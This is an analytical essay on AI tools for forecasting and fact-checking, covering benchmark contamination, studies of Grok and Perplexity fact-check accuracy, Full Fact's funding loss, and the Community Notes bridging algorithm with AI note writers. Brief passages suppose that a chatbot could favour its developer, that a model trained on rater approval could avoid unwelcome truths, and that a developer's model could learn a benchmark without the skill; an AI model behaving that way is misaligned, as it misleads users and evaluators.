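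Fixed sets of questions lose their value as tests once models have trained on text that contains the answers. The 914 questions from 2024 can no longer test a current model fairly, although resolved questions remain useful for training, as Mantic's work shows. Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. Metaculus cites a study in which models asked to ignore a known outcome differed by 52% in Brier score from models that didn't know it.

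Tournaments and live benchmarks have lasted better because they keep replacing their questions. When Metaculus's series began, the best plain bot ran on GPT-4o. Metaculus kept its method largely the same, so the series could show both that bots had caught up with the Pros and that scaffolds had begun to matter more. Such a series becomes more informative as models improve. Human forecasts for comparison are harder to keep up to date. Metaculus recruits Pros for its comparisons, but ForecastBench went about two years without new superforecaster predictions. That gap is now the main objection to its most important result.

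Software now routinely writes forecasting questions. In 2024 Forethought recommended training AI systems to write questions and work out the answers later, but worried that models weren't quite good enough to make this easy. By 2026 Metaculus was running MiniBench, a fortnightly tournament in which software creates and resolves every question, and expected this to make the results only slightly noisier. More than half of the bot makers surveyed found MiniBench useful for improving their bots.

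The work was useful early, but its lead may not last, since any developer with a capable model can now generate questions. Automatically generated questions may also stop being useful for comparing strong systems sooner than other questions do. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the questions ForecastBench builds from data series.

Models trained only on older data look the most durable in principle, because newer general models can't replace them. Testing which methods work for five-year forecasts requires a model with no training data about those five years, and each new release is trained on more of it. Without such models, researchers have to use recent questions and try to keep out later information. Murphy used four safeguards, but an audit still flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results. Metaculus describes an earlier system that narrowly beat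 the human crowd on 177 past questions, a result that was not repeated on a different set.

This value is still mostly unrealised. Forethought suggested in 2024 that developers could train models on text in chronological order and save versions along the way. Developers would have to decide to do this before an expensive training run, and someone would first need to show on small models that it doesn't make them worse. Old web pages are also hard to date reliably. A nonprofit could date the pages and run the small trials, but only an organisation with a great deal of computing power could train a strong model this way. In 2026 Forethought still listed such models among the most useful things to invest in for forecasting.

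Forecasters have the weakest record on the questions that matter most for AI policy. An official choosing between two rules needs to know what would happen under each. In a test about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new benchmark for conditional questions. It is also testing whether AI can predict the effect of a single decision in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

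Forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Better scaffolds for forecasting ordinary questions won't necessarily correct this error, because the best humans and the best AI systems have both been making it.

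## Fact-checking tools when chatbots and platforms check claims themselves

A forecast can be checked against what happens, but there is no comparable way to check whether a minister's claim about hospital appointments is misleading. Researchers therefore usually test AI fact-checkers by comparing them with human ones. Chatbots also use articles from fact-checking organisations when answering, although such products might replace those organisations.

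Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has used machine learning since 2016. It builds its own epistemic tools and publishes its income, though it isn't an AI safety organisation. Google was one of its biggest funders until 2025.

### From noticing a claim to publicising the verdict

The table breaks fact-checking into steps. ClaimReview, in the last row, is a shared format for labelling fact-checks so that search engines and other software can recognise them.

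| Step | Nonprofit tools | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a claim | Monitor news, broadcasts, video and social media | Usually wait for a user to ask |
| Decide whether it merits checking | Score claims for a fact-checker to review | Leave the choice to the user |
| Match it to earlier checks | Alert staff when someone repeats a checked claim | May find the earlier check in a web search |
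| Find evidence | Help people search; people contact sources | Search the web |
| Reach a verdict | Leave it to people | Give one in about a minute |
| Get it seen | ClaimReview labels; warnings on Facebook posts | Show it to whoever asked |

Full Fact's software does the most in the early steps. On a typical weekday it processes about a third of a million sentences, including live transcripts of political debates. One model removes claims that nobody can check yet, such as predictions. Others identify each claim's topic and speaker and estimate how much it deserves a fact-checker's time. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. The software flagged it, and a fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and got a newspaper to correct its story.

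On X, users have to notice which claims need checking and ask Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly when someone tags it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok. Almost 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and 17.8% asked Grok to verify something. Relying on users to ask works well for claims that people already doubt, but nobody may ask about a false claim that every reader finds plausible.

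General models now do part of the matching step within Full Fact's own product. Its first matching tool often confused different people or places, so engineers added name recognition and trained another model to predict matches. Full Fact has since added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages. The charity still needs its archive of past checks and staff who will ask an MP to stop repeating a false claim.

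The two approaches differ most in whether AI judges if a claim is true. In February 2025 Full Fact said it never asked a model this, because no model could answer reliably. People write all its checks, and at least two senior colleagues review each one, according to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*. Grok answers that question directly. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests for verification from January and February 2026 and found that Grok's median reply took 59 seconds.

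Bobek and colleagues found that few people see most of those replies. Full Fact reaches a wider public partly through Meta, which pays it to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and shows users the results in labels. The charity's head of public affairs says these labels reach people who would never visit its website (Tobitt 2026, *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss*).

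Other fact-checkers use Full Fact's tools too, though fewer than before. Full Fact (2024) counted 45 organisations in 26 countries, and its *Annual Review 2025* counted 29 in 14 countries a year later. The end of an Arabic pilot may explain some of the fall, since Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* says more than 25 organisations took part between 2023 and 2025.

Full Fact sells licences for its AI tools, but they bring in little. Its *Funding* lists one sale above £25,000 in 2024, worth £93,474 and connected with the Arab fact-checkers, and none in 2025. Most fact-checking organisations are small and poor, so a company has little reason to build software for them. The monitoring tools therefore fit fairly well with the kind of neglected work philanthropy can support.

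### How often chatbots get it right

Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. They also had human fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the research, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

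Grok does not necessarily make mistakes on 42% of posts. If professionals disagree this often, many of the posts have no obvious verdict, and Grok agrees with a given professional nearly as often as another professional would. But the answer can depend on which bot a user tags. On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false.

Models score lower on tests that require more precise ratings. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They averaged the F1 scores for the six ratings, with 1 being a perfect result. Without web search, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the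 scores of the two Gemini models.

The researchers also gave the models short summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well largely by picking the right summary and copying its verdict. That is realistic for claims someone has already checked, but the score is little evidence of how well a model would check new ones.

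Finding evidence seems to be the main difficulty with new claims. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that AI systems in earlier research reached 54% to 73% accuracy when they had to find their own evidence and more than 81.6% when people supplied it. Chen and colleagues turned the news agency AFP's published fact-checking guidelines into instructions that an AI agent could consult as it worked. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model, but the best combination was still wrong about 23% of the time. GPT-4o-Mini with the instructions beat GPT-4o without them by 3.4 points and cost about 61% less.

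These figures probably understate what the best assistants can do now. DeVerna and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and Chen and colleagues tested no 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) covers newer models but includes only ten recent false claims. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B each identified most of these claims as incorrect. GPT-5's reasoning matched that of human fact-checkers 64.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.8% for Qwen3-32B. Different reasoning can still be sound, so this mainly shows that a verdict alone reveals little about how a model reached it.

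Breaking news is harder to check because there may be no reliable article to find. In November 2025, Grok and Google Lens's AI overviews both misidentified fake images as real pictures of an attack on a train at Huntingdon. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar problems in June 2025, when AI-generated footage and recycled war videos flooded X. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news separately, and most of the claims they tested were old enough for the answer to be online.

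### Google as funder and distributor

Google helped create the tools that Full Fact now has to maintain without Google. According to Google News Initiative's *Scaling fact checking with Artificial Intelligence*, a Google fund was the first to back this work, when few others believed in the prototype. In 2019 Google awarded the charity $2 million through its AI Impact Challenge and lent it seven developers for six months. By 2024 Google was providing more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income, directly or through funds it supported.

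Full Fact (2025) announced in October that Google had cut or failed to renew all of this funding. It believes that Google and other technology companies wanted to please the US administration. As the organisation that lost the money, Full Fact may not be impartial, but it doesn't suggest that Google stopped paying because Gemini had made the tools unnecessary.

The charity cut 11 jobs, about a quarter of its staff, and now probably publishes fewer fact-checks. It kept its fact-checking, technology and policy work, and it can continue developing the software because it owns the rights. The charity offered the tools to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network.

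Full Fact's accounts don't yet show the full loss of Google's funding. Its income rose slightly in 2025, to £3.05 million, partly because Google still contributed about £360,000 that year and partly because other funders gave more. One trust raised its donation from £25,000 to £210,000. Anyone replacing Google's money now would be keeping an existing service running. Its users and costs are known, so it is easier to evaluate than a new tool, though the funder would still need to ask whether another donor would have provided the money.

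Google also withdrew much of the publicity it gave to fact-checks in general. In 2015, a small group that included The Washington Post's Glenn Kessler developed the idea for ClaimReview, code that publishers add to an article to state what someone claimed and what the fact-checker concluded. A search engine can then show both beside the link. By 2025, fact-checkers had labelled more than 250,000 articles with it, according to Poynter (2025). Google estimated in 2019 that people saw these results roughly 4 billion times a year.

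In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop showing the labels in search results. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) criticizes Google for giving fact-checkers no warning and for showing generic results that leave out the fact-check's conclusion. Google told the International Fact-Checking Network that the change affected very few results and that its tests showed no effect on traffic to the pages.

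Both sides could be right. Someone who reads "false" in the search results doesn't need to open the article, so the label could have informed many people without adding visits. Removing the label would then leave traffic unchanged, but fewer people would learn the verdict.

The replacement can also mislead. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025) describes a fact-check of the claim that three million people had attended a London rally, which police estimated at 110,000 to 150,000. Google's description of the article used text from deep in the page and implied that the march was about the Iraq war and had drawn more than a million people. In a small survey, Full Fact found that 10% to 15% of searches showed its work in a way that suggested the opposite conclusion. Full Fact doesn't give the number of searches or a comparable figure from before June 2025,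 so the survey can't show how much of the problem the withdrawal caused.

An article reposted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* argues that search engines built on language models made Google's decision almost inevitable, because they don't need such rigid categories. That would be an unusual kind of absorption, with general models replacing a shared standard. But ClaimReview is open, and Full Fact still adds it to its articles. Bill Adair of Duke University, a long-standing supporter, wants others to do the same, partly so that AI search tools can use the labels.

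### What assistants take from published checks

AI search tools already use fact-checkers' articles. When DeVerna and colleagues let two GPT models search the web without supplying any summaries, 44% of one model's answers and 46% of the other's linked to PolitiFact's article on that exact claim. Among answers that included any links, about 70% linked to it. The study used only claims that PolitiFact had checked, so these figures overstate how often assistants depend on fact-checkers for ordinary questions. They do show that the models often find a professional fact-check when one exists.

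On X, readers often can't tell whose work an answer from Grok is based on. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

Fact-checkers get very little in return. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries and found that 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company, down from 5% a year earlier. Almost all publish without a paywall, and 62.8% don't block AI companies from collecting their articles.

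Assistants could therefore weaken the organisations they rely on. If people stop visiting fact-checkers' websites, donations may fall and funders may see less reason to pay. The available figures don't show this happening yet. In the survey, 62% of organisations said their audience grew in 2025 and 13.9% said it shrank. Revenue fell at 45.3% of the organisations surveyed, but the report attributes this mainly to Meta's withdrawal from fact-checking in the United States and the end of USAID, the American aid agency. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) gives a total of 437 active fact-checking projects in mid-2026, only 27 fewer than at the 2024 peak.

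None of these figures measures how much traffic or income assistants have taken. They are self-reported, and "audience" includes followers on social media, so growth in short videos could hide a fall in website visits. The closest evidence that assistants are replacing human fact-checking concerns unpaid volunteers. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* cites an estimate that activity on Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, fell below its earlier trend after Grok arrived.

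Fact-checkers' income may be slow to fall when they lose visits, because it depends more on a few funders than on readers. Grants supplied 46.2% of the average organisation's revenue in 2025, and Meta's programme supplied 34.3%. The survey suggests that money is already affecting coverage. The share of organisations checking claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year, though the survey doesn't show whether they chose to narrow their work or had to.

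If coverage keeps shrinking, assistants will have less to cite on new claims while still doing well on old ones, so benchmarks built from past fact-checks would be slow to show the decline.

### How much of fact-checking is replaceable?

A chatbot already replaces much of what a fact-checker could offer someone who wants to know whether a post is true. Fact-checkers worldwide labelled about 250,000 articles with ClaimReview in ten years. X users made more than six times as many requests to two chatbots in eight months, though many of these will have been about the same posts.

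Chatbots also answer questions about accurate claims, which professional fact-checkers mostly ignore. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a definite verdict. Only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional organisations were "true", because professionals mainly select claims that look false. A reader who wrongly doubts an accurate post would rarely find a professional check confirming it.

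In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. If a nonprofit built another fact-checking chatbot, it would add little unless it were clearly more accurate or reached people who wouldn't use the others.

Original reporting is harder to replace. The prostate cancer study's author corrected the report because a fact-checker got in touch, so a web search before then could not have found the correction. Full Fact obtained 74 corrections and clarifications in 2025. One investigation, into a claim that Britain had the world's 12th-largest "female health gap", led to corrections from the House of Commons library, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and several MPs. An AI agent could find such errors and email requests for corrections, and may soon do both well. It is less clear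 that editors would act on thousands of automated requests, since part of Full Fact's influence comes from its reputation and from having staff who can answer for a mistake.

Independence matters most when the claim concerns the company that runs the chatbot. Grok's developer and X are both part of Elon Musk's business, so a user who asks Grok about a claim involving X is relying on an interested party. The results above don't show whether chatbots are more lenient towards their developers, but users would struggle to notice if they were.

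Full Fact has relied partly on funding from the companies it criticises. Even in 2025, Google and Meta directly supplied about a quarter of its income. It still published its attack on Google Search that September, three weeks before it announced the loss of Google's funding. The timing doesn't show that the criticism caused the loss, and Full Fact gives a different reason, but a charity takes a risk whenever it criticises a major donor.

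Independent work may be easiest to justify when it checks the assistants themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports experiments with 705 Americans, who changed their beliefs after a chatbot's fact-check even when the check was wrong or inconclusive. Forethought worries that a mediocre tool could win people's trust early and then be hard to replace. It suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of such tools, which may cost less than building competing ones.

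Full Fact has begun work on an AI Trust Benchmark, which will measure the accuracy, sources, timeliness, consistency and balance of models such as ChatGPT. A £400,000 grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation covers the first year. Frontier developers can run similar tests, but they can't evaluate their own products independently. The benchmark also doesn't compete with them for users, but like the forecasting benchmarks, it will need new questions regularly.

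## How public-interest designs enter large platforms and AI models

A small nonprofit project can aim to have a frontier developer copy its feature, because getting the company's much larger product released even a month earlier can be worth more than the nonprofit's own tool. The nonprofit may still lose its users and look like a failure.

A design can enter a large company in four ways. The company can adopt a method that outsiders have published. Its engineers can try to raise its scores on an outside benchmark, as some developers may already be doing in forecasting. People who worked on the idea elsewhere can join the company or advise it. Or a working demonstration can convince managers that users want the product.

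### Direct and indirect strategies

In Forethought's 2024 essay, Finnveden distinguishes direct strategies from indirect ones. A direct strategy aims to improve how well AI reasons or how people use it, for example by developing ways to check AI's answers where the truth is hard to verify. An indirect strategy produces demonstrations, tests or arguments showing that AI will soon be very good at such reasoning, so that others invest and prepare.

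Indirect work is easier in several respects. Builders can quickly measure whether a demonstration works. The plan can still succeed if the method becomes obsolete or the organisation loses to richer rivals, because the demonstration may already have changed what those rivals do. Finnveden is still only moderately enthusiastic, because people at AI companies may base their expectations on a general impression of how clever the newest model is. A demonstration in one field would then hardly affect those expectations.

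Finnveden also suggests starting such work inside AI companies. Their staff are important users because they make high-stakes decisions, and if outside tools ever fall too far behind, someone inside will already be doing the work. An outside team can get part of this benefit by consulting the companies' staff while building its tools.

### How bridging-based ranking works

These arguments can be tested against the record of Community Notes, although a company built that system. Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, a threshold that a coordinated group could reach.

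Twitter replaced this rule with bridging-based ranking, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the method. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, from four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more generous user u is than average. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note's score is the remaining term, i_n, which measures the helpfulness that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if it scored at least 0.40 and was marked unhelpful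 if it scored −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings.

The system is not given raters' politics. It estimates all four terms from past ratings by choosing values that keep the squared prediction errors small. It also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for μ, i_u and i_n as for the viewpoints. The method therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness.

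In an invented example, μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for every rater, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Share helpful | Score (i_n) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.30 | Needs more ratings |
| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.55 | Appears |

Note A would win a simple vote, but its ratings average 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The equation fits those ratings with a score of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5 (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0). Note B's ratings average 0.75 on both sides, so its viewpoint is 0 and its score is 0.55 (0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75). The penalty would lower both scores slightly without changing either result.

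The 2022 version ran this calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had disagreed too often with the provisional results, along with people who had written poor notes. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the method in surveys of the platform's users. People who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old vote, the reduction was 22%. Republicans' opinion of the notes improved more than Democrats' did. In a later, larger survey, the reduction with the new method was about 26%.

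### From Polis to Twitter, Meta and TikTok

Polis, an open-source tool released in 2012 and now run by a nonprofit, had already used a similar idea. Members of a group submit short statements and vote on one another's. Polis then clusters people with similar voting patterns and shows how much support each statement has in each cluster, as Ovadya and Thorburn describe in *Bridging Systems*. Taiwan has used it in consultations on digital policy. In 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it for a 25-year plan, and more than 80% of respondents agreed on 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas. Community Notes uses different mathematics, placing people along a continuous scale instead of sorting them into groups.

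It is unclear how much Twitter took from Polis. Wojcik and colleagues cite Polis as earlier work, and Wired reported in 2022 that it had influenced Community Notes. But Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built Community Notes, don't mention Polis in a 2024 interview, *The Making of Community Notes*. They trace the idea to late 2019 and cite Wikipedia as evidence that crowdsourcing could work. They spent a long time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, before the bridging method did best in their tests. Jay Baxter, who led that work, had previously worked on recommender systems, which use the same kind of equation as the bridging method to predict what each person will like.

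Academic work on bridging seems to have developed alongside Twitter's algorithm. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) proposed the approach for social media in May 2022, when Twitter was already working on its version. Wojcik and colleagues say the field that coined the term developed at the same time as their own work.

Outsiders had a clearer influence on the rest of the product. Emily Thai joined the team as an embedded consultant from the University of Chicago and helped run an academic advisory board. Thai recalls that the board could draw on research showing that online communities should start small and build norms. The pilot opened with 500 people, while most Twitter experiments began with at least 1% of users. The team says its own uncertainty was also a reason for starting small. Research on anonymity contributed to the decision to hide contributors' names, as did complaints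 from contributors who didn't want their names on a correction of the president.

Twitter published both the code and the ratings, which made the algorithm easy to copy. Meta announced in *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) that it would start from X's open-source algorithm and might change it later. Meta also kept other parts of the design, such as requiring notes to link to a source and hiding their authors' names. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings count, the same minimum Twitter used in 2022.

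TikTok's Footnotes feature copies the idea of Community Notes but not its code. TikTok (2025) described the Footnotes ranking as "inspired by the open-sourced system" on other platforms, and Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* reported that TikTok would use its own algorithm.

### What the notes achieve

Notes seem to make individual readers less likely to spread a post. In Twitter's randomised test, people who could see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who couldn't. Findings on a post's overall spread are less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and a later study by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

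Timing could explain part of this disagreement. If most of a post's audience has already seen it, a note can sharply reduce further sharing but hardly affect the total audience. One study estimated that a typical post gets half its views within 79 minutes. Baxter and colleagues reply that the viral posts most likely to receive notes circulate for much longer, often up to a day.

Comparisons with professional fact-checkers also conflict. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, says notes took a median of about five hours in the first days of the Israel–Hamas war, while fact-checks of some of the same claims took two to four days. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark*, which draws on interviews with former Twitter executives, reports that notes usually reach viral posts later than Meta's fact-checks did.

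Notes can also have side effects. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites research in which notes provoked angrier replies and brought more followers to the accounts they corrected. According to the review, there is not enough evidence to judge how effective notes are.

Only about 10% of the Community Notes written on X are published, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes after a year and a half, or about one note for every 28 contributors. It also said that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Despite this reach, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking website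 had debunked.

Baxter thinks it is good that many notes stay hidden, because not all of them are accurate or well written. But the rule can also block accurate notes when one side won't accept them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that ballot counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged against Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claims. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. Corrections about AI policy could be blocked in the same way if the subject becomes strongly partisan.

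### AI writers and a model trained on ratings

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but people still rate the notes to decide which ones appear. X's own system, the Community Writer, is by far the largest. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X displayed. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to appear as everyone else's. They also received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because the system deletes notes that are doing badly.

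The Community Writer seems to add many more notes than it displaces. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, or 186 for every 100 before. At its June share, the Community Writer would have written 97 of those 186, and everyone else would have written 89, down from 100. On these figures, nearly nine in ten of its notes would not otherwise have appeared. The estimate is rough because it applies a June share to a September total and assumes that other writers would have stayed at 100 without the Community Writer.

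The Community Writer may also have led to notes being proposed sooner. When it and someone else both proposed a note on a post, it was first 60% of the time. It can still take hours to detect a post, since half of the posts in the largest group it monitors were more than three hours old when they entered that group.

The programme is open to outside builders, but DiResta found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate it. Of the 65 accounts that began the admission process, some of them X's own, 32 published a note and 19 were still active in mid-2026. DiResta built a bot to correct election rumours and found that government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot had to wait for journalists or fact-checkers to publish the same facts. Reading officials' posts on X would have required paid access.

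With the Community Writer, the Community Notes design, first used to select notes written by people, now helps train a frontier developer's models to write them. SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes and develops Grok, further trained a version called CN Grok on Community Notes data so that it would write notes people find helpful. Another customised Grok predicts whether raters will accept a draft.

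This example shows how a reasoning tool can shape a model, but not how outsiders can, since one company controls both. Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok only as a note writer, so there is no sign that the Grok chatbot has learned from the same ratings. Raters' approval is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy, and a model that learns from it might avoid true statements that one side dislikes as well as false ones.

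Other frontier developers couldn't easily repeat this exercise. X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can study them, but its rules forbid developers from using X content to train frontier models.

Polis has reached frontier developers mainly through people. In 2023 its co-founder Colin Megill advised OpenAI on deliberation in very large groups and helped award $1 million in grants to teams working on the problem. That same year, Anthropic was exploring how to use Polis to steer a model's behaviour. Both companies were evidently interested, but to credit Polis with an effect on their models, an evaluator would need to find a rule or behaviour that changed because of what participants chose.

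### Evidence that an outsider caused the change

Meta has said that it started from X's code, but how much the code mattered is less clear. TikTok planned its own algorithm, and Meta could presumably have written one too. In an article on redesigning social media, Nieman Lab reported that Facebook had already used the basic logic of bridging outside its main feed. The open code may therefore have been unnecessary, even if it saved Meta some months of work and gave it a tested example to cite.

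It is even unclear whether X's design helped or harmed Meta's users. If Meta would have ended its US fact-checking programme anyway, the design gave users something in place of those checks. But having a ready-made replacement may have made it easier for Meta to end the programme, in which case the design also contributed to the loss of the checks. Meta publicly explained the change by saying that experts have political biases and that notes would operate at a larger scale, which is consistent with both possibilities.

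The evidence that Polis influenced Twitter is weaker, because the two systems share an idea but no known code. An internal document from 2020 or 2021 that discussed Polis as a model would strengthen it, as would an engineer's account of what the team would have tried without Polis. A citation in the 2022 paper shows only that the team knew of Polis by the time it published.

Each route leaves different traces. Copied code may keep unusual thresholds or old mistakes, which are unlikely to appear twice by chance. If a benchmark influenced a developer, the developer's scores should rise faster on that benchmark than on similar tests it wasn't tracking, although this could also mean that its model learned the test without improving the underlying skill. When someone moves to a company, an evaluator can check whether the company's plans changed soon afterwards, and whether similar companies made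 the same change without such a hire. A demonstration's influence is the hardest to trace, because managers who saw and liked it may already have decided to build the product.

### What a company can leave out

Anyone can download X's code and data and reproduce its decisions about which Community Notes to show. Outsiders have used this access to check the notes' accuracy, measure their effects and write some of the code that scores them. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) criticises the algorithm for giving all raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology. Goyal and colleagues propose a version that also accounts for raters' quality, which is intended to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better.

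Meta could use the code without adopting this openness. In September 2026, it still said it was working on how best to share information about how its system works. Until it publishes its current algorithm and ratings, outsiders can't tell how far its system has moved from X's, or whether an improvement like the one from Goyal and colleagues would help. They can still judge the notes that appear, as Mantzarlis (2026) did for notes from the US midterms in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*.

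A copied design can also have weaker consequences for misleading posts than the system it replaces. Meta often reduced the distribution of posts that failed a professional fact-check, but it doesn't do so for posts with community notes. It also exempts advertisements from notes, so a misleading claim can go uncorrected if someone pays to promote it.

Users have more secure control over individual notes than over the system. X's builders say that they have no button to promote or demote a particular note and have never changed one's status. If something goes wrong, they would rather take the whole system down and improve it than change a single note's status. This protects notes from a manager who dislikes a correction, but the company can still remove all of them at once. Volunteers would keep the public code and data but lose the space under the post, which makes the notes useful to other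 readers.

Companies sometimes drop such features, as Google did with ClaimReview labels. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States three months after announcing that it would. A project that relies on a company's copy of its design for long-term impact should allow for the copy possibly lasting only a few years.

### Designing for copying or keeping control

The main argument for encouraging copies is that large platforms can reach many more people. Bowling Green's Polis consultation drew thousands of people, about a tenth of the county's population, while Meta's notes reached more than 200 million people in one month. If a company's copy kept only a tenth of the original's benefit per user but reached a thousand times as many people, it would do a hundred times as much good in total. The original project could take credit only for the part of that good that its influence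 caused.

Being copied is also a realistic aim for a team that expects to fall behind. The team can publish a method, show that it works and move on before a frontier developer's version takes its users. If it keeps control of the tool instead, it must pay for staff, computing and marketing for as long as the tool exists.

Public-interest developers have the strongest case for keeping control of a tool when its value depends on who runs it, as with independent tests of chatbots. A company may also copy the visible feature and leave out the safeguards that made it reliable. If the weaker version looks good enough, funders may stop supporting the original. A comparison of reach alone would miss this loss, because the company's version would have many users.

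Community Notes would have achieved little under outside control, because a note has to appear beside the post it corrects. During the first pilot, people had to visit a separate site to read the notes, and few did. For designs like this, most of the task is getting a platform to adopt them, and a nonprofit that insisted on hosting the system itself would lose nearly all its readers.

A licence can preserve some openness after a company copies a project's code. Polis uses the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its users the changed code. SpaceXAI released the Community Writer under Apache 2.0, which lets companies keep their changes private. Strict terms might lead a company to choose other code or write its own, and no software licence stops it from using the general idea. A small project therefore has to decide whether wider adoption or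 stronger disclosure requirements matter more to it.

An outside project can also give its design away and keep checking how companies use it. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* monitors the share of notes on X that AI systems write, without Indicator having to run a social network. Such monitoring takes few resources as long as the company publishes its data. A project that can negotiate should therefore ask for continued access to that data before it helps a company adopt its design, because it will have much less leverage afterwards.

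## Choosing work that better general models will not erase

A team that has given its design to a large platform has to choose its next project, and general models will keep improving during that project. Durable work keeps its value after those models improve. In Forethought's 2024 essay, Finnveden gives two tests for durable work. Extra computing power shouldn't solve the problem by default, and companies shouldn't already have a strong reason to solve it.

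These tests rule out some work that would help epistemic tools a great deal, because frontier developers want it anyway. Finnveden would leave it to industry to train models on AI-generated data, build agents that can work on a task for longer, and teach those agents to use software made for people.

### The bitter lesson

The test about computing power is based on Sutton's (2019) argument about the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton observes that researchers usually plan as if computing power were fixed, so they can improve a system only by building in what people know about the problem. This works at first, but computing gets cheaper so fast that general methods that can use much more of it perform better not long after a typical project ends.

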